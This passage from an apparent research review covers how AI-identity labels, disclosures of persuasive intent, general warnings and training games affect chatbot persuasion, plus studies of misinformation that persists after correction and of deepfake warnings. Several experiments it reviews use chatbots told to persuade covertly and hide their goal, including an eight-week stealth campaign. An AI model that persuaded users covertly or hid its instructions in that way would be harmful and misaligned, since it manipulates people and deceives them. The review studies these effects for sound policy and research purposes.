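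Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which helps false claims that sound factual, and as cold, which hurts careful explanations. They tested neither idea, and their choice of posts allows a simpler explanation. In a trial run, they had kept only accurate posts that scored above 3.5 and false posts that scored between 1.5 and 2.5. If the label just made readers less sure of their own judgment, ratings would move towards the middle of the scale, so accurate posts would score lower and false ones higher. People's attitudes to AI only partly fit this explanation. Those who disliked AI marked down labelled accurate posts more, and on the food topic the label raised their ratings of false posts less, but no such difference appeared on the disease topic.

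The setting was also unusual because Lin and Zhang told participants in advance that some posts would be wrong. Each person usually saw both labelled and unlabelled posts, so the red line must have looked like a clue to which ones were wrong. The study used only eight posts on two topics, so the result needs repeating before anyone treats it as a general effect of AI-identity labels.

The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes other contrary results from health research. In studies by Ji and Zhang, an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, though strong arguments made up for some of the loss. In a study by Ballot and colleagues, 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. Their belief in the theories fell, and it fell further among those who thought they were talking to a human. This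 conflicts with the result of a larger, very similar experiment by Boissin and colleagues. Overall, an AI-identity label on text most likely has a small effect that depends on the topic, the wording and what readers already think of AI.

### Labels about process and labels about harm

An AI-identity label describes how content was made. Wittenberg and colleagues call this a process-based label and contrast it with a harm-based label, a mild form of falsity warning that the content could mislead. The difference matters for policy because Article 50 requires only process-based labels, while much of the public worry about AI content concerns deception.

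Their second experiment, with 4,356 Americans in December 2023, separated the effect of the AI wording from that of the warning. Each person saw one of 29 social media posts with a misleading AI-made image. The post had either no label or one that described the image as AI-generated, described it as edited or digitally altered, warned that it could mislead people, or combined the warning with one of the descriptions. On average, adding the AI wording lowered belief in the post's claim by 0.18 standard deviations, and adding the warning lowered it by 0.14. Together they lowered it by 0.34 compared with no label, with no sign that either strengthened the other's effect. As in the first experiment, the AI wording alone hardly affected people's stated willingness to share the post (−0.07, with an interval that spans zero).

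All the posts in both experiments were misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement, even if it came from distrusting every labelled image. Process-based labels also go on accurate content, where such distrust is a mistake. Wittenberg and colleagues cite research in which an AI label made headlines seem less accurate whether they were true or false, because people assumed that AI had invented the whole story.

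Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled content. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues on labelled images. As intended, the labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI-made pictures. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled pictures. People became more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made pictures, apparently because they took the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

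That inference would be unsafe even if every AI image had a label, because people can lie with real photographs. In practice, many AI images have no label. LeeYouk also reports an audit in which researchers uploaded content with standard machine-readable marks of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labeled only 61% of the uploads and commonly removed the marks. The marks that Article 50 requires will help readers only if platforms preserve and display them.

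Harm-based labels avoid some of these problems because they go only on content that someone has judged misleading. That also makes them much harder to apply. A company can label all its chatbot's replies "AI-generated", but it has to identify the false ones before it can label them "false".

### When people think they are talking to a human

The best-known evidence that identity matters predates the current generation of chatbots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment in which a chatbot made sales calls to a company's customers. Purchases fell sharply when the chatbot revealed at the start of the call that it was a machine.

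The experiment measured real purchases, which few later studies have done, but it is weak evidence about belief. A customer who hears that the caller is a machine can lose interest before considering the offer. Also, few people in 2019 had ever had a useful conversation with a machine. Lin and Zhang cite the experiment as evidence that the effect of disclosure depends on how familiar people are with AI, and people are far more familiar with it now.

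Luo's result suggests that the later studies may disagree because the label matters mainly to people who believed they were dealing with a human. It would then resemble the "Sponsored" label, which helped on David Beckham's coffee post but was redundant on the coffee company's own. This explanation fits the sales calls, the imitation BBC page and the COVID-19 conversations. It also fits Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's trial of a political chatbot, where an AI-identity label had no effect but a disclosure of intent halved the chatbot's persuasive effect.

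Mistakenly believing that a human wrote a message cannot be enough on its own to make the message more persuasive. In the American policy experiment, about four in ten readers without a label thought a human had written the message. If that belief had led them to give the message extra weight, a label correcting it should have made a visible difference, but it did not. Boissin and colleagues convinced people that they were talking to a human expert, and the model persuaded them no better than when they knew it was an AI.

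A human speaker probably makes a message more persuasive only when people are relying on something that the human brings. A BBC journalist, for example, is accountable for errors, and someone buying over the telephone may have little to go on except the seller's word. When a message about drug imports lists its evidence, readers need to trust the writer much less, so learning that a machine wrote it makes little difference. This explanation fits most of the results, but it was formed after the fact, and no experiment described so far was designed to test it. The COVID-19 study fits it badly, because those conversations presumably relied on evidence as well.

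### Whether a label that changes nothing has failed

To conclude from the American experiment that AI labels do not work, one must assume that readers should have been less persuaded once they knew an AI had written the message. Whether they should have been depends on how much of the message was argument and how much was testimony.

Gallegos and colleagues report in their preprint that they had GPT-4o use two techniques, presenting evidence and citing the support of experts. Neither the evidence nor the experts' support depends on who wrote the message, but readers must trust the writer to report both accurately. In 2024, readers who saw an AI label and knew that language models invent facts had good reason to be careful, but so did readers who saw no label, because the text was anonymous. It is hard to say why an AI label should have made people believe the message less than no label did,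 so finding no difference between the two does not count against the label.

A human policy expert usually knows whether a claim is right and risks their reputation by getting it wrong. A careful reader should therefore give an AI's factual claims somewhat less weight than an expert's, at least for 2024 models. The estimates of one to two points are consistent with a small discount of this kind, but also with no discount. If readers applied no discount, they ignored a difference that should have mattered to them.

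A label that made the debunking chatbot less persuasive would have done harm, because more people would have kept their unfounded beliefs. Wang and colleagues point out a similar problem in their own result. The label made the article seem less accurate, although the text was the same with or without it. They warn that compulsory labels could reduce trust in correct information.

Conversely, a label can greatly change how credible posts seem and still fail. The label in the Chinese experiment made true posts less credible and false posts more credible. Measuring only the average credibility of labelled posts would have missed this, because the two effects would have partly cancelled out. To judge whether a label helps people calibrate their trust, which is the Commission's stated aim, researchers need to compare how much more people believe true statements than false ones, with and without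 the label.

An even better test would compare argument with testimony. One group could read a chatbot's reasons for thinking that night flights are dangerous, and another could read its account of thirty years as a pilot. A label that works should make only the second less persuasive. None of these experiments made that comparison. The American messages gave their author no name, employer or life story, so there was little for the label to discredit. Gallegos and colleagues expect labels to reduce an AI's persuasiveness more if it starts to write in a personal, human-sounding style.

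## Telling people that the speaker means to persuade them

An intent disclosure tells people what a chatbot is trying to do, which an AI-identity label leaves out. Psychologists call this kind of disclosure forewarning, and they tested it with human speakers for decades before anyone could try it with a chatbot. In a typical experiment, researchers tell students that they are about to hear a speech against something they believe, and sometimes also that the speaker wants to change their minds. The researchers then compare these students' opinions after the speech with those of students who weren't warned.

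### Counterarguing and reactance

A warned listener may counterargue, looking for flaws in what she hears and remembering reasons for her own view. She may also resist because she resents the pressure, a response psychologists call reactance. According to the theory Jack Brehm published in 1966, people who feel that someone is threatening their freedom to hold an opinion restore that freedom by rejecting the message, and they can do so without thinking about the topic.

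The difference matters because a user who counterargues should at least find more to reject in a bad argument than in a good one, while a user who resents the pressure will reject both. But people mostly counterargue to defend what they already believe, so counterarguing is not impartial either.

*Forewarned and Forearmed* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) combined the results of forewarning experiments going back to the early 1960s, all of them on messages that people initially disagreed with. The table gives the average effect of a warning on agreement with the speaker, in standard deviations. Negative numbers mean the warning made people more resistant.

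| Experiments | Effect of the warning |
|---|---|
| All 17 comparisons | −0.38 |
| Warning gave only the intent to persuade | −0.45 |
| Warning gave only the topic and the speaker's position | −0.42 |
| Warning gave the intent, topic and position | −0.39 |
| Topic with immediate consequences for the listener | −0.92 |
| Topic without them | −0.01 |
| Distracting task between warning and message | 0.20 (not significant) |

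Warnings reduced persuasion but did not eliminate it. In seven comparisons with people who got neither a warning nor a message, warned listeners were on average 0.21 standard deviations closer to the speaker's position. If this average and the average reduction from warnings held in a single experiment, the message alone would have moved people by 0.59, and about 36% of that effect would have remained despite the warning. This estimate is rough because the two averages come from partly different studies. The results also varied widely, and a calculation that allows for differences between studies gives a range of −0.15 to 0.61 for the 0.21 figure.

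The pattern in the table fits counterarguing better than reactance. Warnings had no effect when a distracting task kept people from thinking, and they worked best on topics people had reason to think hard about. If reactance were the main cause, warnings that mentioned the intent to persuade should have produced more resistance than those that gave only the topic and position, but they did not.

Reactance may still contribute. Petty and Cacioppo (1979), in *Effects of Forwarning of Persuasive Intent and Involvement on Cognitive Responses*, warned some students that a message was meant to persuade them and found that they were less persuaded, produced more counterarguments and had fewer favourable thoughts. The effect was larger among students whom the topic affected directly, as the researchers had predicted from reactance theory. Wood and Quinn calculated that the warning reduced agreement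 by 1.32 standard deviations among these students and by 0.17 among the others. But a theory based on counterarguing predicts the same difference, and few of the older experiments measured people's motives directly.

### Time to prepare

Counterarguing takes time, so a warning might work better if it comes a few minutes before the message. In two experiments published in 1977 as *Forewarning, cognitive responding, and resistance to persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo told people the topic and position of an upcoming message, then had them write down their thoughts during a delay before it arrived. Wood and Quinn calculate that these people ended up 0.74 and 0.75 standard deviations further from the speaker's position than people who had received neither warning nor message, so the message's remaining influence was negative. The experiments were small, with 120 and 45 people in these comparisons,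 and writing down one's thoughts takes more thought than reading a notice.

Whether a delay between the warning and the message helps depends on what the warning contains. In *Temporal delay, type of forewarning, and resistance to influence*, Hass and Grady (1975) warned people either ten minutes before a message or just before it. Warning them of the intent to persuade increased their resistance in both cases. Warning them of the topic and position did so only with the ten-minute delay, presumably because it gave them time to prepare objections. People who know only that a speaker wants to persuade them can't prepare objections in advance, but they can listen more critically.

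People also have to care enough about the topic to use the time. Across all the studies, a delay made no reliable difference. But in the three studies that varied the delay and used topics that mattered to the listeners, waiting 2 to 10 minutes increased resistance by 0.34 standard deviations.

Before the message arrives, a warning can have the opposite effect. In 20 comparisons, people who expected a persuasive message moved 0.37 standard deviations towards its position. The shift was largest when they expected an expert, and it disappeared if the researchers cancelled the speech. Wood and Quinn think people were protecting their pride, since someone who already partly agrees cannot look gullible later. Researchers who measured opinions straight after a disclosure could therefore wrongly conclude that it had backfired.

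A notice on a chatbot usually appears seconds before the conversation, which leaves the user no time to prepare. But in a written chat, she can stop to think before each reply, unlike a student listening to a recorded speech.

### A chatbot that reveals its instructions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran their experiment in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 began to apply. Their 1,500 participants were British adults from an online panel, with quotas for sex, age and party. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra argued for one of 60 policies. Its instructions were to act as a canvasser who persuades with information, to lead with facts that the user probably didn't know, and not to reveal its goal. The researchers did not tell the model which notice a person had seen, so it could not adapt its tactics to the notice.

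People in the control group went straight to the chat. Those in the label group first saw a card with the EU's "AI generated" badge and a statement that they would be talking to an AI chatbot. They had to stay on that page for at least ten seconds. Banners above and below the chat repeated the message.

The intent group's card added the chatbot's goal, which was to make participants support a named policy, or support it more strongly if they already did. It also showed the opening lines of the chatbot's instructions, including the order to keep this goal quiet, and a note that the chatbot would use facts, evidence, data and expert opinions. The banner on the chat page repeated that the chatbot was instructed to change participants' opinions.

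| | No notice | AI-identity label | Label and intent disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy (100-point scale) | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Knew they had talked to an AI chatbot | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

In equivalence tests, the label's effect on persuasion fell within the limits of ±3.7 points. Its other effects also fell within preset limits, which were 5.2 points out of 100 for warmth towards the chatbot and 0.4 points on a seven-point scale for how manipulative people found it.

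The intent disclosure left about half of the chatbot's influence in place, and plausibly between 27% and 65%, since the 95% interval on the difference from the control group runs from 4.4 to 9.2 points. Compared with the label alone, the disclosure raised persuasion knowledge by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale, counterarguing by 0.49, and ratings of the conversation as manipulative by 0.62. Anger hardly changed and stayed below 2 on the scale in every group, so here too the evidence favors counterarguing over reactance. But people answered these questions after giving their final opinion on the policy, so the researchers cannot show that counterarguing caused the resistance.

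People who saw the disclosure did not lose interest. Everyone had to complete two rounds of chat and could continue for up to six, and the intent group wrote slightly more messages than the control group (3.4 against 3.0). Outside an experiment, though, many people would close the window if they read that a chatbot was meant to change their opinion, so a disclosure could protect people more in practice than it appears to here.

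Disclosure may also become less protective if people see it every day and stop paying attention. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested only one model with one style of persuasion, so disclosure may protect people less against others. They also tested the whole card at once, so they cannot tell whether the resistance came from learning the chatbot's goal, its method or its orders to hide the goal. The last is unusual, since an honest campaign would have no such orders to disclose.

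### Why half of the effect remains

Only 79% of the intent group remembered the disclosure afterwards. If it had no effect on the others, it reduced persuasion by about 8.6 points among those who remembered it, which would leave roughly a third of the influence.

Others may already have guessed that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. People in the control group tended to agree that it was, with an average rating of about 4.6 out of 7. If people already suspect this, a disclosure gives them little new reason to doubt the chatbot's arguments.

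The most important reason is probably that the arguments were good. The researchers' automated fact-checker rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims accurate. Someone who learns a relevant fact about a policy has reason to change her mind, even if the source is trying to persuade her.

Suppose a user learns that a railway company is paying for Captain Reyes to talk people out of night flights. The captain's point about pilots losing sight of the horizon is as sound as it was before, but the user should now wonder what the captain has left out, such as how rare accidents are at any hour. The more she thinks is missing, the further she should move back toward her original view, though probably not all the way.

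The 6.3-point shift therefore doesn't show whether people discounted the chatbot too little or too much. To find out, researchers would need to know where people's opinions settle after hearing the best case from both sides. If a balanced briefing moved support by 6 points, the disclosure would have worked almost perfectly, but if the briefing didn't move support at all, half of the distortion would have remained.

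### A warning that names no purpose

A much vaguer warning may work nearly as well. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 American participants that language models are not always accurate or balanced, that they "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate", and that they may emphasize one side of an issue. This warning combines a fallibility notice with a general caution about persuasion, but does not reveal whether the chatbot in question is trying to persuade anyone.

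In one experiment, GPT-4.1 argued about housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the other, Grok 4.5 argued about one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty. Across both experiments, warnings reduced the change in people's opinions by 48%, with a 95% interval from 37% to 60%. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

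In the second experiment, another group got the general warning and was then told which side the chatbot would take. Opinions in this group moved 3.5 points less than with no warning, compared with 3.2 points less for the general warning alone. The extra detail made no detectable difference, but each estimate is uncertain by more than three points in either direction, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected.

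The warning clearly reduced persuasion, but the estimate of 48% is less certain than its interval suggests and could be off by a lot. Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage reduction for each topic and style of argument, then averaged the percentages. Averaging the raw differences instead gives a reduction of 2.1 points from an average change of 8.4 points without a warning, or only about a quarter, because the two methods weight the experiments differently. The chatbot also nearly always argued against people's initial views, and people who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again. Some of the 8.4 points may therefore not be persuasion, in which case the warning removed a larger share of the true effect than either percentage implies.

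### Who writes the disclosure

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want regulators to require disclosure of a chatbot's purpose as well as the fact that it is an AI, and they suggest borrowing from the European Union's rules on political advertising. Regulation 2024/900 requires political advertisements to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. If the advertiser used personal data to choose its audience, people must also be able to learn the main criteria and the reasoning behind them. The regulation does not cover chatbots, but the same approach would mean stating what a chatbot is meant to achieve and how it has been instructed to do so.

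The company or campaign running the chatbot would write the notice, and it could lie. A regulator can establish that a chatbot is an AI by looking at it, but to check its stated purpose, the regulator would need to see its actual instructions and perhaps how it was trained. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr accept this and conclude that disclosures should be legally binding and open to audit.

Honest campaigns also have a reason not to disclose their intent. People who saw the intent disclosure found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it, by about a third of a point on seven-point scales. A campaign that voluntarily discloses its purpose therefore loses half of its persuasive effect and some of its reputation, while a competitor that hides its purpose loses neither. A disclosure rule would have to apply to everyone, so a government using a chatbot to explain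 a vaccination programme would suffer the same losses.

A general warning avoids the problem of honesty, because an app store, a school or a browser could show it without knowing any particular chatbot's purpose. But the warning would also appear on chatbots with no hidden purpose, where it could make people doubt balanced answers. Orchinik and Rand did not test it on such a chatbot.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

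Research on financial and medical advice gives two more reasons for caution. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who had seen the jar up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high, and they exaggerated more when they had to disclose this. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not by enough, and their estimates were worse than when the conflict of interest stayed hidden. Advisers may have felt that exaggerating was acceptable once the listener had been warned, or they may have inflated their figures to offset the discount they expected.

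In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that when an adviser discloses a personal interest, people can trust the advice less and yet be more likely to follow it. Rejecting the advice looks like an accusation and denies the adviser the reward. This pressure to comply eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private.

Neither effect was likely to appear in the British chatbot experiment. The chatbot had no information about the disclosure, so it could not exaggerate to compensate. The survey page rather than the chatbot revealed the intent to persuade, and people gave their opinions privately on a slider. Sah and colleagues found less pressure under these conditions. A harder test would use a chatbot that tells people in a friendly voice that it earns a commission, then waits for their answer. Salvi and colleagues came closer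 to this with their bookselling chatbot, whose "Sponsored" labels barely reduced sales, but they did not measure whether shoppers felt obliged to the chatbot.

The people who write a chatbot's instructions can also feel licensed by a disclosure, even if the model cannot. A company that has put a notice on the screen may decide it is free to make the chatbot persuade more aggressively.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

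If intent disclosures work by exposing a hidden purpose, it matters how much hidden persuasion can change people's views. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and gave American voters four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups for another eight weeks. In the stealth group, the chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against the user's view.

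The eight-week stealth campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36. If the policy had been on a ballot, the stealth campaign would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21.

The two groups received very different amounts of persuasion, so this result does not show that hiding one's intent makes persuasion weaker. The stealth chatbot brought up basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject. When it did come up, sentences naming it totaled about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 for the open chatbot. To isolate the effect of secrecy, the researchers would have needed a group that got the same brief remarks along with a notice explaining them.

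A side experiment during the first four weeks comes closer to separating the effect of secrecy from that of quantity. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions either to present social media favourably or to be balanced. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. Hidden persuasion can therefore work when the user spends a whole conversation on the topic, which people seldom do with politics in ordinary use.

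People in the open conversation were not told that the chatbot meant to persuade them, but they rated it 1.55 standard deviations higher on trying to persuade them than people who had chatted about autumn rated theirs. It still persuaded them, so recognizing persuasion afterward is evidently not enough to prevent it. The British disclosure may have worked better because people knew the goal before the first message and could keep it in mind as they read the rest.

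Users were also slightly more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations), and slightly less willing to keep using it. All of them knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, and this mild forewarning may have reduced the effect.

The placement of a notice matters for disclosure rules because a disclosure can do little about a chatbot that mentions a policy once a month, when there is little influence to remove. There is far more to remove when users come to the chatbot to talk about the very thing it has instructions to promote.

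### Training people in advance

Teaching people how language models work does not require anyone to be honest about a particular chatbot. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player plays a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate model answers and choose between two responses to earn a reward. They also see examples of manipulation and produce a persuasive message about losing weight.

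Of 274 American adults, about half played the game and the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Each then talked to one of three chatbots running on GPT-4o, which asked for a donation to Save the Children, tried to get money from them without stating a reason, or helped them book a hotel while featuring certain options. Those who had played the game had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. At that reduction, if 50 in 100 people would have gone along without the game, about 37 would do so after playing it.

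The evidence is weak, because the 95% interval on the reduction in odds runs from 4% to 65% and the study involved no real money, although the researchers asked people to act as if it did. The game raised people's scores on a questionnaire about AI literacy, but people with higher scores were no less likely to give in, so better understanding of AI, at least as the questionnaire measured it, does not explain the result. The examples of manipulation may have served as a forewarning, in which case a few sentences on a card could have the same effect in much less time.

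The game also reduced donations to the charity, so it did not teach people to resist only the swindler. The amounts pledged suggest that players may still have been more discerning. Among people who agreed to pay, players pledged more to the charity than non-players ($72 versus $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 versus $61), but these groups were small. Fan and colleagues measured everything in a single session, so they do not know whether the resistance lasts.

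## Information people know to be false but still use

People often keep using information in their reasoning after learning that it is false, which psychologists call the continued-influence effect. A falsity warning should still be the easiest disclaimer to follow, because it identifies the item that is fake or untrue, whereas an intent disclosure leaves people to work out which parts of a message to doubt. Psychologists have mostly studied the effect with corrections that come after the false information, and only more recently with warnings that come before it.

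### The warehouse fire

In the best-known demonstration, Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), American psychology students read a booklet of short messages about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one to a page. In one message, a police investigator reported that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in the closet where the fire may have started. Other messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes. The investigator later sent a correction saying the closet had been empty. A comparison group read from the start that it was empty.

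The students then answered questions about the story, such as what could have caused the explosions and why the insurer might refuse to pay. Anyone applying the correction would leave out the paint and gas. Many students still mentioned them, and did so more often than the comparison group, although both groups remembered the story about equally well.

An earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), reports one such experiment with 64 students. Those who read the correction gave an average of 3.5 to 4.0 answers that assumed someone had stored dangerous materials carelessly, while the comparison group averaged 1.3. Yet more than 90% of those who read the correction recalled it.

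Some of these students read the correction on the next page, before any mention of smoke or explosions. They had little time to draw conclusions from the paint and gas, yet they used those details about as much as students who read the correction near the end. People evidently draw new conclusions from information they already know is false, in addition to keeping old ones.

People can use a false report without believing it. *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (Johnson and Seifert, 1993) describes another experiment, in which 64.5% of students mentioned the paint or gas at least once without contradicting it. But only 13.1% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. (Both figures include students who never read a correction.) Students asked what *could* have caused an explosion may also be guessing, and the story mentions few other possible causes.

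The effect is probably smaller than the first experiments suggested. In *I know It's false, but I keep thinking*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated the study online with 44 French speakers, who divided points among possible answers instead of writing their own. People who had read the false report and its correction gave 21.7 of 60 points to answers based on the report, and the comparison group gave 15.8. The difference was 0.69 standard deviations, less than half the 1.52 in the original study.

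Laurent and colleagues also describe an attempt by Connor Desai and Reimers in which the two groups did not differ. The comparison group read that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty, so they were thinking about paint and gas too. Everyone also had to spend at least ten seconds on each message, which may have helped them absorb the correction. In a doctoral thesis, *(Dis)continuing the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2018), Connor Desai objects that the research relies on a small set of unrepresentative scenarios.

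### A gap in the story or a lapse of memory

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect. According to the gap explanation, people understand an event by building a mental model of what caused what, and a correction leaves a gap in the model. Without the paint and gas, nothing accounts for the oily smoke and the explosions, and people seem to prefer an explanation they know is wrong to having none. If so, a correction should work better when it supplies another cause, and false details that explain nothing should have little influence to begin with.

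The memory explanation is that a question about explosions brings gas cylinders to mind automatically, while remembering that the closet was empty takes some effort. People who don't make the effort use the false report. If this is right, it should help to repeat the correction, or to warn people about the effect so that they check what they remember. Repeating the falsehood should make things worse. (The sleeper effect is a similar failure over a longer period.)

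Johnson and Seifert's 1993 experiments tested the gap explanation. In the first, 61 students read one of three versions of the story. Some never read about paint or gas in the closet, but learned that a shop across the street sold both. Of these students, 80% remembered what the shop sold, but they made only 1.1 inferences about such materials on average. Students who read about the closet made 3.9 without a correction and 3.4 with one, so about 83% of the influence remained. Remembering paint and gas was not enough by itself to make students use them in their inferences, but students did so when the story gave these materials a role in the fire.

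In the second experiment, with 81 students, one version followed the correction with another cause, the gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious steel drums that firefighters had found in the warehouse.

| What students read | Inferences based on paint and gas | Direct mentions of paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a correction | 4.14 | 3.71 |
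| Paint and gas, then a correction and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

Measured by inferences, 92% of the influence remained after the plain correction and only 23% when the story also pointed to arson, as the gap explanation predicts. Direct mentions of the paint and gas hardly fell in either case. But that count includes the students' summaries of the story, where someone might list the paint and gas simply because the reports had mentioned them, so it probably overstates how much people relied on that information.

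### Warnings before a correction

In *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) compared giving readers another cause with giving them a warning. They had 125 psychology students read about a minibus accident. An early message described the passengers as elderly people returning to their nursing home. Four of the five groups later read that the passengers were not elderly, and one of these groups also read that they were college hockey players coming back from a victory party.

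Two other groups got a warning before reading. One was told that the media sometimes release facts without double-checking them. The other got a specific warning that explained the continued-influence effect and gave two examples. Afterwards, the researchers asked questions such as why it had been hard to get people out of the minibus, and counted the answers that assumed the passengers were frail or elderly.

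| Group | Average number of references to elderly passengers | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 5.06 | 100% |
| Correction only | 4.04 | 80% |
| Correction, with a general warning beforehand | 3.36 | 66% |
| Correction, with a specific warning beforehand | 2.12 | 42% |
| Correction that named the hockey players | 2.22 | 44% |

The percentages rest on the assumption that people who had never heard of elderly passengers would not have mentioned any. In a second experiment, students who read from the start that the passengers were young did not mention any elderly ones.

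With only 25 people in each group, the modest benefits of the plain correction and the general warning could be due to chance. The general warning did help students who remembered the correction. The specific warning worked about as well as naming the hockey players, and the two together worked better than either alone. In the second experiment, students given both averaged 1.04 references to elderly passengers, compared with 4.64 among those given the specific warning but no correction. About 22% of the influence remained, and 17 of 42 students still made at least one such reference.

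Telling students that the passengers were hockey players worked, which supports the gap explanation. The specific warning also worked even though it gave students no new facts about the accident, which supports the memory explanation. Both processes probably contribute. Doubting the correction seemed to matter less. Ecker and colleagues asked 17 students whether they had believed it, and the doubters made about as many references to elderly passengers as the believers did (1.29 and 1.30 on average).

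### How large the effect is on average

These experiments suggest that a bare correction achieves little, but the average across studies is far more encouraging. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 people. Corrections did not entirely eliminate the effect of misinformation, but the remaining effect was a correlation of only 0.05 in size, or about a tenth of a standard deviation, and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

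Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked less well when people had encountered the falsehood several times, when the correction was delayed, or when the falsehood came from a credible source. Corrections worked better when they were coherent, fitted the audience's worldview, and came from the same source as the falsehood.

Laboratory stories may also make correction look easier than it is. Walter and Murphy's *How to unring the bell* (2018) combined 65 studies of how far corrections reduce belief in misinformation. The correlation was 0.48 for misinformation invented by researchers, but only 0.14 for misinformation already in circulation. People have no stake in the details of an invented story, such as who was on a minibus. Rebuttals also worked better than warnings given in advance (0.38 versus 0.16), which is a bad sign for disclaimers, most of which appear before the message.

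None of these averages is very reliable. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, argues that readers should not take them at face value, because meta-analyses almost always include badly designed studies. His example is research on correcting scientific misinformation, which experts still dispute. Chan and Albarracin published a meta-analysis of that research, Butler and colleagues responded with an article whose title asserts that corrections are effective, and Chan and Albarracin (2025) defended their work in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. The influence that survives a correction seems to range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the falsehood and on what the correction puts in its place.

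### Beliefs that outlast a debriefing

People can also keep the conclusions they drew from information after learning that it was false, which is known as belief perseverance. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard ran two experiments in which 60 schoolgirls and 144 female undergraduates did an unfamiliar task of telling items apart. The researchers told participants that they had done well or badly, then revealed that they had assigned the scores at random beforehand. Participants who had been told they did well still thought more highly of their ability at the task than those who had been told they did badly. In one experiment, other students watched and overheard everything, including the debriefing, and also kept their first impressions of the participants.

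A fuller debriefing worked much better. When the researchers also explained perseverance, the tendency of a first impression to remain after the evidence for it is gone, participants generally gave up their mistaken views of themselves.

A likely reason is that people explain their scores to themselves. A student told that she did badly may remember other times when she missed small details, and those memories are real. The bare debriefing discredits the score but not the memories, and she may not realize that she looked for them only because of the score. Once she knows this, she can discount them. The specific warning about the minibus story gave students the same kind of knowledge in advance.

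Another experiment is closer to a fiction label. In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) had people read two case studies suggesting either that risk-takers make better firefighters or that they make worse ones, then revealed that they had invented the cases. People's beliefs about real firefighters still leaned towards what the cases had suggested. The researchers attribute this partly to the explanations people construct. People can easily think of reasons for either conclusion, such as that a bold firefighter reaches victims sooner or that a careful one avoids collapsing floors.

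Captain Reyes's stories of near misses could have the same effect. A user who hears them may think of her own reasons to believe night flying is dangerous, and those reasons will remain after she remembers that the captain is fictional. If they are good reasons, she has learned something. But if the captain had praised the calm air and empty skies at night, she might have found equally good reasons to feel safe.

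### A deepfake with a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky extended this research to AI-made video in three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 people. Their warnings came before the video, so viewers did not have to undo a belief they had already formed.

In the first two experiments, Americans watched a minute of footage, apparently shot in secret in a bar, in which an invented official named John Carter admitted taking a bribe. An actor had performed the scene, and software had replaced his face with another man's. In the first experiment, viewers who got the specific warning rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average on the scale from −3 to +3, compared with −0.40 in the group that could not hear the incriminating words. They also rated him 1.3 points less suitable for public office than that group did.

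The second experiment added the original footage, without the face swap, and a generic warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". The comparison group averaged −0.29.

| Warning | Guilt rating after the deepfake | Influence remaining | Guilt rating after the real video | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 100% | 2.18 | 100% |
| Generic | 0.73 | 42% | 1.49 | 72% |
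| Specific | 0.62 | 37% | 1.29 | 64% |

Clark and Lewandowsky also counted the people who judged Carter guilty and gave the video as a reason. After the deepfake, the figure was 86.5% with no warning and 47.1% with the specific warning. It was 10.4% in the comparison group. By this measure, 48% of the deepfake's influence remained despite the specific warning.

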